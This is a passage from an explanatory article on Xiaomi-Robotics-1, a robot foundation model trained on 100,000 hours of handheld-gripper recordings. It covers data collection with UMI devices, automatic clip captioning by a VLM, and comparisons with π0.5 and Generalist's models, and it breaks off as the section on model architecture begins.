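# Xiaomi-Robotics-1: a robot foundation model trained on 100,000 hours of manipulation recordings

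## What Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is and the problem it addresses

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is a neural network that controls robots. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot's arms, grippers and mobile base. The Chinese electronics and car maker Xiaomi published the technical report on 16 July 2026 and released the code and weights on 5 August 2026, so people outside the company can run the model. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. The main version has 5.1 billion parameters, and Xiaomi also trained versions with 2.6 billion and 10.5 billion to study the effect of size.

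Guo, Jin and colleagues (2026) claim in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* that a robot running their model can follow instructions for household tasks in rooms absent from the training data, with no further training for the task or the room. They call this "out-of-the-box" use. They also claim that engineers can adapt the model to a new task with a small number of demonstrations. Both claims rest on an unusually large training set of more than 100,000 hours of recordings, which people made with handheld grippers instead of robots.

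Xiaomi reported on a humanoid robot's work in its car factory on 14 July, published Xiaomi-Robotics-U0, a model for generating robot data, on 15 July, and announced Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 16 July, according to *10万小时训出“开箱即用”机器人基座模型，小米国内率先验证具身智能Scaling Law* (辛, 2026). The company said at the launch that it would release the code and weights soon, according to *小米发布具身基座模型Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (每日经济新闻, 2026), and did so twenty days later, according to *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (TechNode, 2026). Xiaomi-Robotics-U1, which the company released openly in December 2026, generates and edits scenes as a robot's head and wrist cameras would show them, according to *Xiaomi opens robotics model that edits training scenes across multiple cameras* (TechNode, 2026). Despite its similar name, it is not a successor to Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

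### From a camera image to an arm movement

Roboticists call this kind of network a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The term dates from July 2023, when Google announced its RT-2 model, and soon became standard in the industry (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). Google built RT-2 by training a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text, to output robot commands.

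Suppose a two-armed robot on a wheeled base is standing in a hallway, and someone tells it to "put the shoes in the cabinet". The model receives images of the hallway from the robot's cameras, the instruction, and the robot's current state, such as the position of its arms. A vision-language model (VLM) inside the model processes the images and the instruction together, which lets it match the word "shoes" to the right part of the image. A second, smaller network then computes where the gripper should go.

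For each arm, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 outputs target poses (positions and orientations) for the end-effector, which is the hand or gripper at the end of the arm. It expresses these targets relative to the end-effector's current pose, for example as a distance forward, a distance down and a rotation. The model also outputs numbers that control the base and waist on robots that have them.

The model predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that covers only a small part of the job. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used chunks of 30 steps, lasting one second, in real-robot tests of Xiaomi's previous model. In the hallway, a chunk of that length might only bring the left gripper down towards the nearest shoe. The robot carries out some or all of the steps, the cameras take new pictures, and the model predicts the next chunk. At one second per chunk, a minute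 of tidying takes at least sixty predictions. If the shoe slips out of the gripper, the next pictures show it on the floor, and the next chunk can start from there.

RT-2 ran the same loop with one target at a time. In Lee's example, the model received an image and output the string "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The numbers 128, 91 and 241 specified the gripper's coordinates, the next three specified its rotation, and the last specified how far to open or close it. The robot moved its arm a few inches, and the model received a new image. Moving one can across a counter could take dozens of rounds.

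The model acquires this behaviour by imitation. Each example comes from a trajectory, a recording of images together with the position and opening of the gripper or robot over time. A trajectory of someone putting shoes away contains many moments at which training can stop the recording and ask what happened next. Write $o_t$ for the images at moment $t$, $l$ for the language that accompanies them, and $a_{t:t+H}$ for the movements that followed over the next $H$ steps. Guo and colleagues train the model $\pi_\theta$ by adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

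$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, l)\right]$$

The formula averages over all examples in the training data. Training only makes the model better at reproducing what people did in comparable situations, because the formula doesn't measure whether the robot gets the shoes into the cabinet. The robot's performance therefore depends heavily on how many situations the trajectories cover.

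It also matters what kind of body made the recorded movements. Roboticists call the particular body that a model controls, including its arms, grippers, base and cameras, an embodiment. A single arm bolted to a workbench cannot drive over to the cabinet, and a camera at knee height gets a different picture of the same shoes than one at head height. A trajectory from one embodiment is therefore not automatically good training data for another, which is a difficulty for a company that records most of its data without a robot.

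### Why robot data is scarce

Some of what a VLA needs is easy to get from the internet. Lee describes a test in which Google's researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter next to photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift, which it did. Karol Hausman, then a member of the RT-2 team, later pointed out that the robot data had never included Taylor Swift. The VLM had learned to link her name to her face from web data, and only the arm movements were learned from robot data.

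Likewise, the web has many pictures of shoes and cabinets with text that names them. But a photograph of a tidy cabinet doesn't show the path of the hand that put the shoes there, the angle at which it met each shoe, or the moment it let go, so people have to record these details deliberately.

The usual method is teleoperation, in which a person remotely steers a physical robot through the task while the system stores the images and positions. For the shoe task, this occupies a robot, an operator and a hallway, and someone has to put the shoes back on the floor before each attempt. According to Lee, Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots for RT-2, and its workers used teleoperation to record more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months. That is about 590 recordings per robot per month, or roughly twenty a day, mostly of simple actions such as picking up an object or opening a drawer.

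Guo and colleagues call teleoperation slow, costly and bound to hardware. They also say that teleoperated data tends to be repetitive, because operators stay with a narrow range of tasks and places. For its earlier Xiaomi-Robotics-0, for example, Xiaomi collected 338 hours of teleoperated robots taking Lego structures apart and 400 hours of them folding towels. More recordings of those two tasks would have done little to help a robot with a different one, such as working with a shoe cabinet.

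Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that the internet-scale data behind contemporary large VLMs amounts to something like 100,000 years, using commonly accepted measures to convert words and images into time. Xiaomi's collection is very large for robotics, but its 100,000 hours come to a little over eleven years, which is almost 9,000 times less if Goldberg's years run around the clock. The comparison is loose, since a model doesn't learn the same things from an hour of reading as from an hour of moving a gripper.

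Xiaomi (2026) writes on its project page that the scarcity of large, high-quality datasets was the main limit on how far robot models could grow. Whether data alone can solve this problem is disputed. Goldberg proposes an engineering solution in a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025).

Xiaomi gathered most of its recordings without a robot. A person carrying a UMI device, a handheld gripper with a camera, can record in a home, a shop or a factory. Because these recordings show a gripper in a human hand, the model still has to learn to control a robot's arms. Xiaomi used a second training stage for this, on about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data.

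More than 7,200 hours of robot data came from Xiaomi's own robots, nearly ten times what the company had collected for Xiaomi-Robotics-0. Xiaomi describes the robot share as modest, which is true only relative to the 100,000 hours. The handheld recordings are a much larger and more varied body of data, but they supplemented the robot data rather than replacing it.

### The models Xiaomi compares it with

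Two earlier VLAs recur in the tests of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, and their developers dealt with the data shortage in other ways.

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 appeared in February 2026 and has 4.7 billion parameters, nearly the same as the main version of its successor. Cai and colleagues trained it on public robot datasets, the Lego and towel recordings, and a large collection of images with text. Their main concern was delay, because a model with billions of parameters needs time to compute each chunk, and a robot that waits for the result moves jerkily. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 lets the robot continue the current chunk while the model computes the next one, which takes 80 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, the NVIDIA RTX 4090. In the towel test it folded 1.2 towels a minute, against about 1 for π0.5, the other comparison model. In the Lego test it sorted more bricks per minute than π0.5 but had a slightly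 lower success rate. Xiaomi had hundreds of hours of recordings of these tasks, so we can infer little from the results about how the model would perform in unfamiliar rooms or on unfamiliar chores.

Black, Brown and colleagues (April 2025), in *π0.5* (pronounced "pi oh five"), wanted a robot to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes from which they had no training data. The model comes from Physical Intelligence, a company that Hausman and other former Google roboticists helped found. The team had only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes, so they added recordings from stationary robots, laboratory tasks, verbal instructions from human supervisors, and web images with captions and questions. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework. In use, the model first writes the next small step, such as "pick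 up the plate", and then predicts an action chunk for that step. Robots running it worked through cleaning jobs of 10 to 15 minutes in new homes.

Both teams wanted a robot that works in unfamiliar places. π0.5 was trained on many kinds of data, with few hours from the target robot. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 was trained mainly on a very large quantity of handheld recordings, and then on in-house robot recordings that ran to about eighteen times the 400 hours of mobile-robot data used for π0.5. When Xiaomi-Robotics-1 does better than π0.5 in Xiaomi's tests, the handheld recordings are therefore one possible reason among several.

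Xiaomi's choice of comparison model also matters, because π0.5 was fifteen months old when Xiaomi published the results. Physical Intelligence had since developed π0.6 and, in April 2026, π0.7. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a model of about 5 billion parameters, nearly the same size as the main Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model. They trained it on an even wider mixture of data, including failed attempts and videos of people, and labelled each attempt by speed and quality. They report that it can fold laundry and operate an espresso machine without further training for those tasks. Guo and colleagues cite π0.7 but do not test against it.

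The older model was a practical choice because Physical Intelligence links π0 and π0.5 to a public code repository, and Xiaomi could follow the fine-tuning instructions there. Physical Intelligence did not offer its latest models through an online service until October 2026, after Xiaomi had run its tests. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that customers of this service upload their recordings, and Physical Intelligence trains and hosts the model for them. Still, Xiaomi's July 2026 win over π0.5, a widely available model, does not show how Xiaomi-Robotics-1 would fare against the best model Physical Intelligence had by then.

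### From recordings to a working robot

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 first learns from recordings of people doing everyday manipulation tasks with handheld grippers. Software cuts the recordings into short clips, and a vision-language model (VLM) describes how the grippers and objects change in each clip. Pre-training on these clips teaches Xiaomi-Robotics-1 to produce movements that bring about a described change. Post-training, mostly on robot recordings, then adapts it to real robot bodies and to commands such as "put the shoes in the cabinet". If a task differs too much from anything in the data, engineers fine-tune the finished model on demonstrations of that task.

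## Recording 100,000 hours with handheld grippers

Xiaomi's recordings depend on a handheld gripper that researchers at Stanford University, Columbia University and the Toyota Research Institute introduced in February 2024. In *Universal Manipulation Interface* (UMI), Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024) set out to record people's hand movements in ordinary places without a robot present, yet precisely enough to control one. Earlier handheld devices were mostly limited to simple grasping and slow pick-and-place. The abbreviation UMI now refers to a family of such devices.

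### How the device works

The person recording holds a 3D-printed gripper with two soft fingers and squeezes a trigger to close them. A GoPro camera on the gripper films the fingers and whatever is in front of them. The device weighs 780 grams. The gripper's parts cost $73, and the camera and accessories cost $298. For two-handed tasks, the person holds a gripper in each hand.

The camera is the only sensor, so the training data contain only what it records. At wrist level the object in the gripper blocks much of the view, so Chi and colleagues used a 155-degree fisheye lens. To test the lens, they had a robot place an espresso cup on a saucer with the handle pointing the right way. The robot succeeded in all 20 trials with the full view, and in 11 of 20 when they cropped the images to 69 degrees, roughly the width of a phone camera's view.

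They also put a small mirror on each side of the gripper. The mirrors appear at the edges of the picture and show the object from other angles, which gives the model some information about depth. The benefit of the mirrors is less certain. The robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials without them, 17 with the raw mirror images, and all 20 when software flipped those images first. Differences this small could be due to chance.

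Software works out the gripper's path from the recording. In a new place, the person first moves the gripper slowly around the scene for about a minute, and the software builds a three-dimensional map from visual details in the video. For each frame of the later recordings, it calculates where the camera must have been to get that view. Engineers call this technique simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). Fast movements blur the picture, so the software also uses the GoPro's accelerometer and gyroscope to track the gripper through short stretches where the video is unusable. These sensors are also needed to work out how far the gripper moved, because in video from a single camera, a short movement near a small object can look the same as a long movement near a large one.

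Printed markers on the fingers let the software measure the gripper's opening in every frame. Some earlier systems recorded only "open" or "closed", which is too coarse for throwing because the moment of release depends on the object's width. The exact opening also gives a little information about grip force, since the soft fingers deform more when the person squeezes harder.

Chi and colleagues checked the tracking against a motion-capture system on 14 tasks. The average error was 6.1 millimetres in position and 3.5 degrees in rotation. Tracking becomes unreliable where the camera sees few distinct visual features, for example in a room with plain white walls. *FastUMI*, a later design, uses an off-the-shelf tracker instead.

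### Why a person's recording can train a robot arm

A UMI recording contains no joint angles or motor commands. Chi and colleagues made these recordings usable for robots partly by mounting the same camera on the robot's wrist, in the same position relative to the same kind of fingers. The robot's camera images then look almost identical to the recorded ones.

They also described every movement relative to the gripper's own current pose. Write $T_t$ for the gripper's position and rotation at moment $t$ in the coordinates of the map, expressed as a matrix. The movement from moment 0 to moment $t$ is

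$$A_t = T_0^{-1}\,T_t$$

The origin of the map depends on where the person happened to start filming. A different origin would multiply every pose by the same matrix $G$, which cancels out:

$$(G\,T_0)^{-1}(G\,T_t) = T_0^{-1}G^{-1}G\,T_t = T_0^{-1}T_t$$

An instruction such as "ten centimetres forward and slightly down" therefore means the same thing in a café and on a laboratory bench. The robot's ordinary control software can calculate which joints to turn.

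In the cup task, the robot succeeded in 5 of 20 trials when the researchers used fixed coordinates instead, probably because they could not align the map exactly with the robot's base. It succeeded in 16 when each position was measured from the previous one, which lets small errors add up. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 outputs relative poses, for which Xiaomi also matches the gripper's axes across robots.

Timing also needs correcting, because a robot's camera and arm both lag, while the video and movements in a UMI recording are synchronised. Chi and colleagues measured each delay and sent commands early to compensate. When they switched this correction off in a task of tossing objects into bins, correct throws fell from 105 to 69 out of 120.

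With these measures, a model trained only on handheld recordings could control more than one make of arm. The cup model succeeded in all 20 trials on the first arm and, without retraining, in 18 of 20 on a Franka arm. Two-armed robots folded a sweater in 14 of 20 trials and washed a dish in 14 of 20. Each task had its own model, trained on roughly 250 to 300 demonstrations.

### Speed and variety

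To measure collection speed, Chi and colleagues counted how many demonstrations the same operator could record with each method in 15 minutes, including the time to reset the scene. In the cup task, the UMI device was more than three times as fast as teleoperation and about half as fast as a bare hand. In the tossing task, it reached 64% of the bare hand's speed, while the operator made no successful throws by teleoperation.

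The comparison somewhat favours UMI because the operator steered the robot with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller moved by pushing and twisting. Chi and colleagues describe newer rigs, in which the operator moves a small copy of the robot's arm, as more intuitive, but they did not test one. UMI's threefold advantage may shrink against such a rig, though the rig would still need a robot in the room.

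Portability probably matters more than speed. Three people took the device to 30 homes, offices, restaurants and outdoor places and recorded 1,400 cup demonstrations in 12 person-hours, or about one every 31 seconds. A model trained on these recordings placed the cup correctly in 43 of 60 trials at two places where no recordings had been made, an outdoor café table and a fountain with water running over its top. A model trained on the 305 laboratory demonstrations never succeeded there, and its arm did not even move towards the cup. The portable set was both larger and more varied, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of size and variety. But the arm's failure to move towards the cup suggests that the model had come to depend on the look of the laboratory.

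### What Xiaomi recorded

Xiaomi applied the method on a much larger scale. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Guo and colleagues describe more than 100,000 hours of recordings from homes, commercial premises, offices, industrial sites and outdoor spaces. Xiaomi's project page reports more than 1,700 "scenarios". A graphic reproduced in The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots* also lists 2.4 million episodes and more than 260 tasks.

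These figures give an average episode of 2.5 minutes, long enough for several actions. Xiaomi's published examples of UMI recordings show the kind of work involved, though they come from the smaller set it used in post-training. In one, a person puts a bottle in a refrigerator with the left hand and a bag of food with the right. In others, someone moves a pink pillow along a sofa or wipes a white sports shoe.

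The recordings average about 59 hours per scenario and 385 hours per task, though the real distribution may be very uneven. It is unclear what Xiaomi counts as a scenario. The Decoder takes the 1,700 scenarios to mean different environments. 59 hours is a long time to record in a single home or shop, but if a scenario is a type of place, the number of rooms could be much higher than 1,700.

The recordings also include video from egocentric cameras, which film from the person's viewpoint. Chi and colleagues used only the wrist view. The wider egocentric view can show where both the bottle and the refrigerator are, but it matches a robot's view less closely because it shows human arms where a robot's camera would show mechanical ones.

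Guo and colleagues don't say who made the recordings, which UMI device those people used, what the recordings cost, or how the hours divide among homes, shops and factories, all of which would help readers judge the corpus. The division matters because Xiaomi's out-of-the-box tests consist of household tasks, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa, for which recordings from homes would be far more relevant training.

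Xiaomi's 100,000 hours would have taken about 370 people six months to a year to collect, at the rate estimated by Ding Yan, joint chief technology officer of the robotics company 鹿明机器人. Ding reckoned that 270,000 hours would take at least 1,000 people that long, according to 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (August 2026). That is 270 hours per person, or five to ten hours a week, so Ding must expect much of the working time to produce no usable recording. Two grippers for each of the 370 people, at the 2024 parts prices, would cost around $275,000, probably much less than their wages.

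### What the recordings lack

A person holding a gripper can reach behind a toaster or twist a wrist in ways that a particular robot arm cannot. Both of the Franka arm's failures with the cup happened because a joint reached its limit. When engineers know which robot they will use and where it will stand, software can discard recordings that the arm could not reproduce. This is harder for a corpus meant for several robots, because one arm may be able to make a movement that another cannot. *FeasibleCap* (2026) instead guides people to stay within a robot's limits while they record.

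The recordings also don't show how to drive a robot. When someone carries a bottle across a kitchen, the device records the gripper's path, but a mobile robot needs commands for how fast to move its base and how far to raise or lower its waist. Guo and colleagues leave these values out of the training calculation wherever a recording lacks them, so Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has to learn to drive from the much smaller set of robot data.

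Most UMI devices don't record touch, and in the original design the only sign of force is the bending of the soft fingers. But the person holding the device feels resistance through the handle and adjusts to it, so a recording of someone pushing a tight lid closed shows movements guided by touch. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) notes that teleoperators often get no tactile feedback and that the resulting data may be poor for delicate handling.

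Several groups have added touch sensing to handheld grippers. *RUMI* (2026), a design from November, includes haptic feedback and cites other UMI devices with touch or force sensors, including ViTaMIn, TacUMI and UMI-FT. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has no input for such signals.

The gripper's two parallel fingers also limit what a person can demonstrate. The gripper cannot roll a pen between its fingertips, for example. Chi and colleagues give its weight, bulk and limited movement as reasons it is slower than a bare hand. DexUMI, a later device, records the movements of a human hand for robots with several fingers.

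### Other answers to the data shortage

Teleoperation avoids most of these gaps. Potter points out that its recordings closely match what the robot can do because they come from that robot. However, Potter understands that only a fraction of the data is useful for training. Companies still collect teleoperation data on a large scale. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) presents more than a million robot trajectories covering 217 tasks. Xiaomi's handheld corpus has 2.4 million episodes but covers only slightly more tasks (just over 260). The teams define tasks differently, so these counts are weak evidence of which collection is more varied.

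Generalist, a company whose founders worked on robots at Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics, has taken the approach closest to Xiaomi's. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of manipulation recordings in November 2025, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. Generalist's *GEN-1* reported that the total had passed 500,000 hours by April 2026, more than five times the 100,000 that Xiaomi announced in July.

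Generalist collects this data with low-cost devices that people wear or hold, and it uses no robot data in pre-training. GEN-1 then needs about an hour of robot data for each task. On tasks such as folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, it succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pre-training. These averages match the separate scores Generalist gives for those three tasks. The increase from 19% to 64% is good evidence that recordings made without robots help a robot. The increase from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret, because GEN-1 had new training methods as well as more data.

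Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports that a robot could attempt a task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or a jar, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. A person could give the demonstration using a pair of handheld grippers. With five minutes of data per task and ten small training steps, the average rose to 83%. Generalist has not disclosed how many hours of recordings it used to train this model.

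Generalist also found that the quality and variety of recordings matter more than volume. It compared models pre-trained on eight datasets from several data-collection partners, although the prediction errors it published differ by less than 5% between the best and worst datasets. If the finding holds, outsiders would learn more from a breakdown of Xiaomi's 100,000 hours than from the total. Academic groups are studying the same kind of data. RDT2 (Songming Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Guo and colleagues cite, explores how far scaling up UMI data can go towards controlling unfamiliar robots without further training.

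Ordinary video is even cheaper because it requires no special gripper. But it doesn't record the hand's position in numbers, and Chi and colleagues add that human hands look and move differently from grippers. One solution is to estimate the missing movements. VideoManip, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, converts people's actions in videos into movements for a multi-fingered robotic hand, according to CMU Robotics Institute's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data*.

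Orca, a model from the Chinese research institute BAAI, learns from 125,000 hours of video without action labels. The Decoder reports that it matched π0.5 on five manipulation tasks. That is impressive for data with no recorded movements, and it weakens the case that large-scale training needs a tracked gripper. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 beat π0.5 in Xiaomi's own tests, but on different tasks, so the two results don't show which kind of data is better.

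Developers can also generate training data by computer. VideoManip uses simulation to turn one video into many variations of the same task, and Nvidia wants to generate synthetic data on a large scale, so that the supply would depend on computing power. But simulated objects may slip, bend or fold differently from real ones. Xiaomi is also working on generated data, with a model called Xiaomi-Robotics-U0. Guo and colleagues list no generated robot recordings among the training data for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, however, and Generalist used no simulation data to pre-train GEN-1.5.

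## Labelling the recordings automatically

A UMI recording contains images and gripper movements but no words, and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 needs all three to learn to follow instructions. Developers usually pay annotators to watch each recording, mark where one task ends and the next begins, and write an instruction for each part.

Xiaomi had people label more than 1,000 hours of UMI recordings in this way for the second training stage. Labelling 100,000 hours would take 50 people a year, even if each labelled an hour of recording per hour. Annotators have to replay recordings to find the boundaries, so the work could easily take several times as long. On its project page, Xiaomi calls manual labelling "infeasible" at this scale. That is a little strong, since making the recordings probably took 185 to 370 person-years. But hand labelling would be slow and expensive, and Xiaomi would have to pay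 for it again whenever it wanted a different kind of label.

One easy way to label recordings is to give every recording of a task the same instruction. *SWAM* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found only 592 distinct instructions among 145,430 trajectories from public robot datasets, or one for every 246. Xiaomi's corpus has about 9,000 episodes per task, so this method would give the same instruction to thousands of quite different movements.

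### Xiaomi's pipeline

In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Guo and colleagues use software instead of human annotators to label the recordings. The software cuts every trajectory into clips of equal length, without trying to find where a task begins or ends. Qwen3.5-27B, a VLM from Alibaba's Qwen team, then writes a caption describing what changes in each clip.

Ordinary processors cut the video into clips, while the VLM that captions them needs graphics processors, which are expensive to leave idle. Xiaomi therefore runs both steps at once, in what programmers call a producer–consumer pipeline. One group of processor threads cuts clips and puts them in memory, which avoids writing millions of small files to disk and reading them back. Another group takes the clips from memory and sends them to the VLM, with hundreds of requests in progress at any time.

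Guo and colleagues say that the whole corpus took "roughly two weeks", while 辛 reports slightly less than that. Two weeks have 336 hours, so the rate was

$$\frac{100{,}000\ \text{hours of recording}}{336\ \text{hours}} \approx 298$$

The pipeline labelled about 300 hours of recordings per hour, or five minutes of video per second. Guo and colleagues don't give the length of the clips, which determines the number of captions. If each clip were ten seconds long, there would be 36 million captions, produced at about 30 per second. With 300 requests in progress at once, the VLM could maintain that rate while taking ten seconds per caption.

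*How to Instruct Your Robot* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a caption several sentences long costs less than a cent. At that price, 36 million captions would cost less than $360,000. This is only a rough guide to Xiaomi's costs, because Kim and colleagues used a different model and at most ten still frames per clip.

### Describing a change instead of giving a command

The annotator's instruction for Xiaomi's recording of the pink pillow is phrased as the kind of command a person would give a robot. It begins "Pick up the pink pillow from the left side of the sofa" and then includes where to put it.

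A state-transition description of the same recording would cover what changes from one moment to the next. Suppose moving the pillow takes 15 seconds and the software cuts the recording every five seconds. The table gives an illustrative description for each clip, next to a shortened version of the instruction.

| Clip | State-transition description | Imperative instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 seconds | The right gripper moves down to the pink pillow at the left end of the sofa and closes on its edge. | Put the pink pillow next to the first pillow. |
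| 5–10 seconds | The right gripper lifts the pink pillow off the seat and carries it to the right. | Put the pink pillow next to the first pillow. |
| 10–15 seconds | The right gripper lowers the pink pillow until it rests against another pillow, then opens. | Put the pink pillow next to the first pillow. |

An annotator who has watched all 15 seconds can write the instruction, but a VLM that receives only the middle clip can't determine where the pillow will end up. A wrong instruction such as "put the pillow on the chair" would be paired in training with a movement towards the other end of the sofa. "Pick up the pillow" would also be wrong, because the gripper is already holding it. The VLM can describe the change using only what is visible between the first and last frames. That description stays accurate even if the person drops the pillow, whereas an instruction to put it on the sofa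 would be paired with a recording of a failure.

Descriptions also specify the movement more narrowly than commands do. The command "Put the pink pillow next to the first pillow" doesn't specify which gripper to use or where to take hold. The caption specifies both because the VLM wrote it after processing the whole clip, including the part that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has to predict. A person giving a robot an order won't supply this much detail, so Xiaomi switches to imperative instructions in the second stage.

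### Errors in the captions

Guo and colleagues don't report how often the captions are wrong. *FineVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several general-purpose VLMs on a similar job, including Qwen3.5-Plus, a much larger relative of Xiaomi's captioning model. The VLMs described 500 videos of robots at work, and a language model compared the descriptions with 10,816 human-checked facts. Given only the video, Qwen3.5-Plus covered 57% of the facts, with partial matches counting as half. About a tenth of the statements in its descriptions were made up.

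In a separate set of questions about the videos, Qwen3.5-Plus correctly identified the active arm about 70% of the time and correctly answered 47% of the questions about paths and rotations. A state-transition description should contain these details.

Xiaomi's clips may be easier to describe, since the test videos averaged more than four steps each. But Qwen3.5-27B is the smaller model, and the test videos show robots instead of handheld grippers. The results suggest Xiaomi's captions contain a fair number of errors, but don't establish the error rate.

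A wrong caption does more harm than an incomplete one. Omitting the direction of a turn gives the model less guidance, but writing "left" for "right" trains it to pair the words with the wrong movement. Occasional slips should partly cancel out over millions of clips, but if the VLM regularly confuses clockwise and anticlockwise, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 will learn the same confusion.

Other teams have checked or scored their captions. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) uses a method close to Xiaomi's to produce about 12 million captions of the change between consecutive pieces of YouTube video. The captioning model also checked whether each caption described an action and matched the video. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a test set and a scoring scheme for caption quality. Guo and colleagues mention neither a second check nor a quality score.

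Xiaomi could also have used the gripper data to catch some errors. If a caption describes the gripper closing, software can check this against the opening measured in each frame. *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* (2025) added gripper and trajectory data to the input for captioning robot videos. This significantly changed where the system divided a task into steps, although some of the divisions were still wrong.

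### Cuts in the middle of an action

Equal-length clips are quick to produce, but a cut can fall anywhere, even just as the gripper closes on a cup. One caption then describes the approach, and the next describes what happens once the cup is in the gripper. This does little harm if both captions are accurate.

Clip length probably matters more. A very short clip may show only a hand crossing the picture, and a caption like "the gripper moves left" does little to prepare the model for a command about a cup. A long clip may contain several actions, so much of its caption describes things that have already happened or that come well after the next action chunk.

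Another problem is that movements starting near the end of a clip can continue past the period its caption covers. If Xiaomi-Robotics-1 predicts one second of movement at a time, as its predecessor did in real-robot tests, and the clips last five seconds, this affects a fifth of the possible starting moments. Software can drop or shorten these examples, but Guo and colleagues don't say how they handle them.

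VLMs can also look for the boundaries between steps. *PDRVLA* (2026) describes a pipeline where Qwen3.8-27B, a later model than Xiaomi's, processes about one frame per second in overlapping windows of up to 128 frames. Software then merges the results into one set of boundaries for each recording. The pipeline and existing labels together covered 20,101 hours, about a fifth the size of Xiaomi's corpus. By October 2026, developers could automatically find meaningful boundaries in very large collections.

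### How much the labels matter

Guo and colleagues don't compare their captions with other kinds of labels, such as plain task names or captions for clips cut at task boundaries. They show examples, from recordings kept out of training, of the pre-trained model predicting a gripper's path from a description. These examples suggest that the model can use the captions, but they don't show whether other labels would have worked better.

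Zhou and colleagues did compare labels, using UMI recordings mixed with egocentric video. Unlike Xiaomi's model, theirs predicts future video as well as movements. They pre-trained versions of it on different captions, then trained each one further on the same 2,500 simulated demonstrations and tested it on 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots.

One brief caption in this experiment was "Pick up the snack." The detailed caption for the same clip added that the snack had a light-blue package, that the right hand grasped it before lifting it, and that the left hand was not used. In scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and clutter, the success rate rose from 47.2% with brief captions to 53.5% with detailed ones. In familiar scenes it stayed at about 84%.

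Zhou and colleagues then shuffled the detailed captions among the clips of each recording, so that many clips had the wrong one. Success in unfamiliar scenes fell by only 1.5 points, to 52.0%. They ran 1,250 trials per version, so a gap that small could easily be chance. This result is mildly reassuring for Xiaomi, whose model also gets further training on cleaner data. But the shuffled captions still came from the right recording and would often have mentioned the right objects, so the experiment is little help in judging the effect of captions with invented objects.

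Some of the benefit of detailed captions may come from varied wording. In another comparison, Zhou and colleagues started with robot data labelled with short, repetitive instructions. Replacing each instruction with 100 paraphrases raised success in unfamiliar scenes from 50.8% to 54.8%, while detailed captions raised it to 56.2%. Most of the gain therefore required no extra information about the movement. Xiaomi's pipeline probably already varies the wording, because the VLM writes a new caption for every clip.

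Wrong labels did more damage in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026). Researchers used software to find and remove demonstrations whose instructions didn't match the movements, then trained models on the rest. The success rate rose from 58.7% to 77.5% on LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks, and from 70.3% to 76.7% on LIBERO-Spatial. Gains on other sets were uneven. The researchers think the instruction matters less when a model can work out the task from the arrangement of the objects. A kitchen counter with a dozen things on it gives fewer such clues, so caption errors may do more harm in recordings from real homes.

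Detailed descriptions and short commands also seem to work better together. Hu and colleagues trained models on both kinds of language in different proportions. In their largest simulated comparison, the success rate on the easier test was 71.8% with short commands, 78.3% with detailed descriptions, and 86.8% with an equal mixture. Real two-armed robots showed the same pattern, with scores of 49.9, 54.4 and 62.7 out of 100. The recordings with detailed descriptions were a smaller selection chosen for variety, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Xiaomi uses descriptions in the first stage and commands in the second, and Guo and colleagues report no test of a mixture.

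The best description may also depend on the task. Kim and colleagues had a VLM caption the same clips in four styles, covering the motion, the scene, the arm's pose, and the step's purpose. No style was best for every task. They then trained a small model to choose and write a suitable description for each task while the robot was working. This raised success on simulated kitchen tasks by 5 percentage points compared with short task labels.

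The motion style is the closest to Xiaomi's captions. On a second set of simulated tasks, a VLA trained with it succeeded 46% of the time, slightly more often than with short task labels (44%) and slightly less often than with descriptions of purpose (48%). To get the descriptions of purpose, Kim and colleagues also gave their VLM the overall task and the labels of the neighbouring steps, which aren't available for a clip cut at an arbitrary moment.

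## How the model turns images and words into movement

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 uses Qwen3-VL as its VLM, from the same Alibaba team as the captioning model. A smaller network, a diffusion transformer (DiT), computes the movement. It uses the VLM's output and the robot's state to turn random noise into an action chunk.

### Two networks joined by attention

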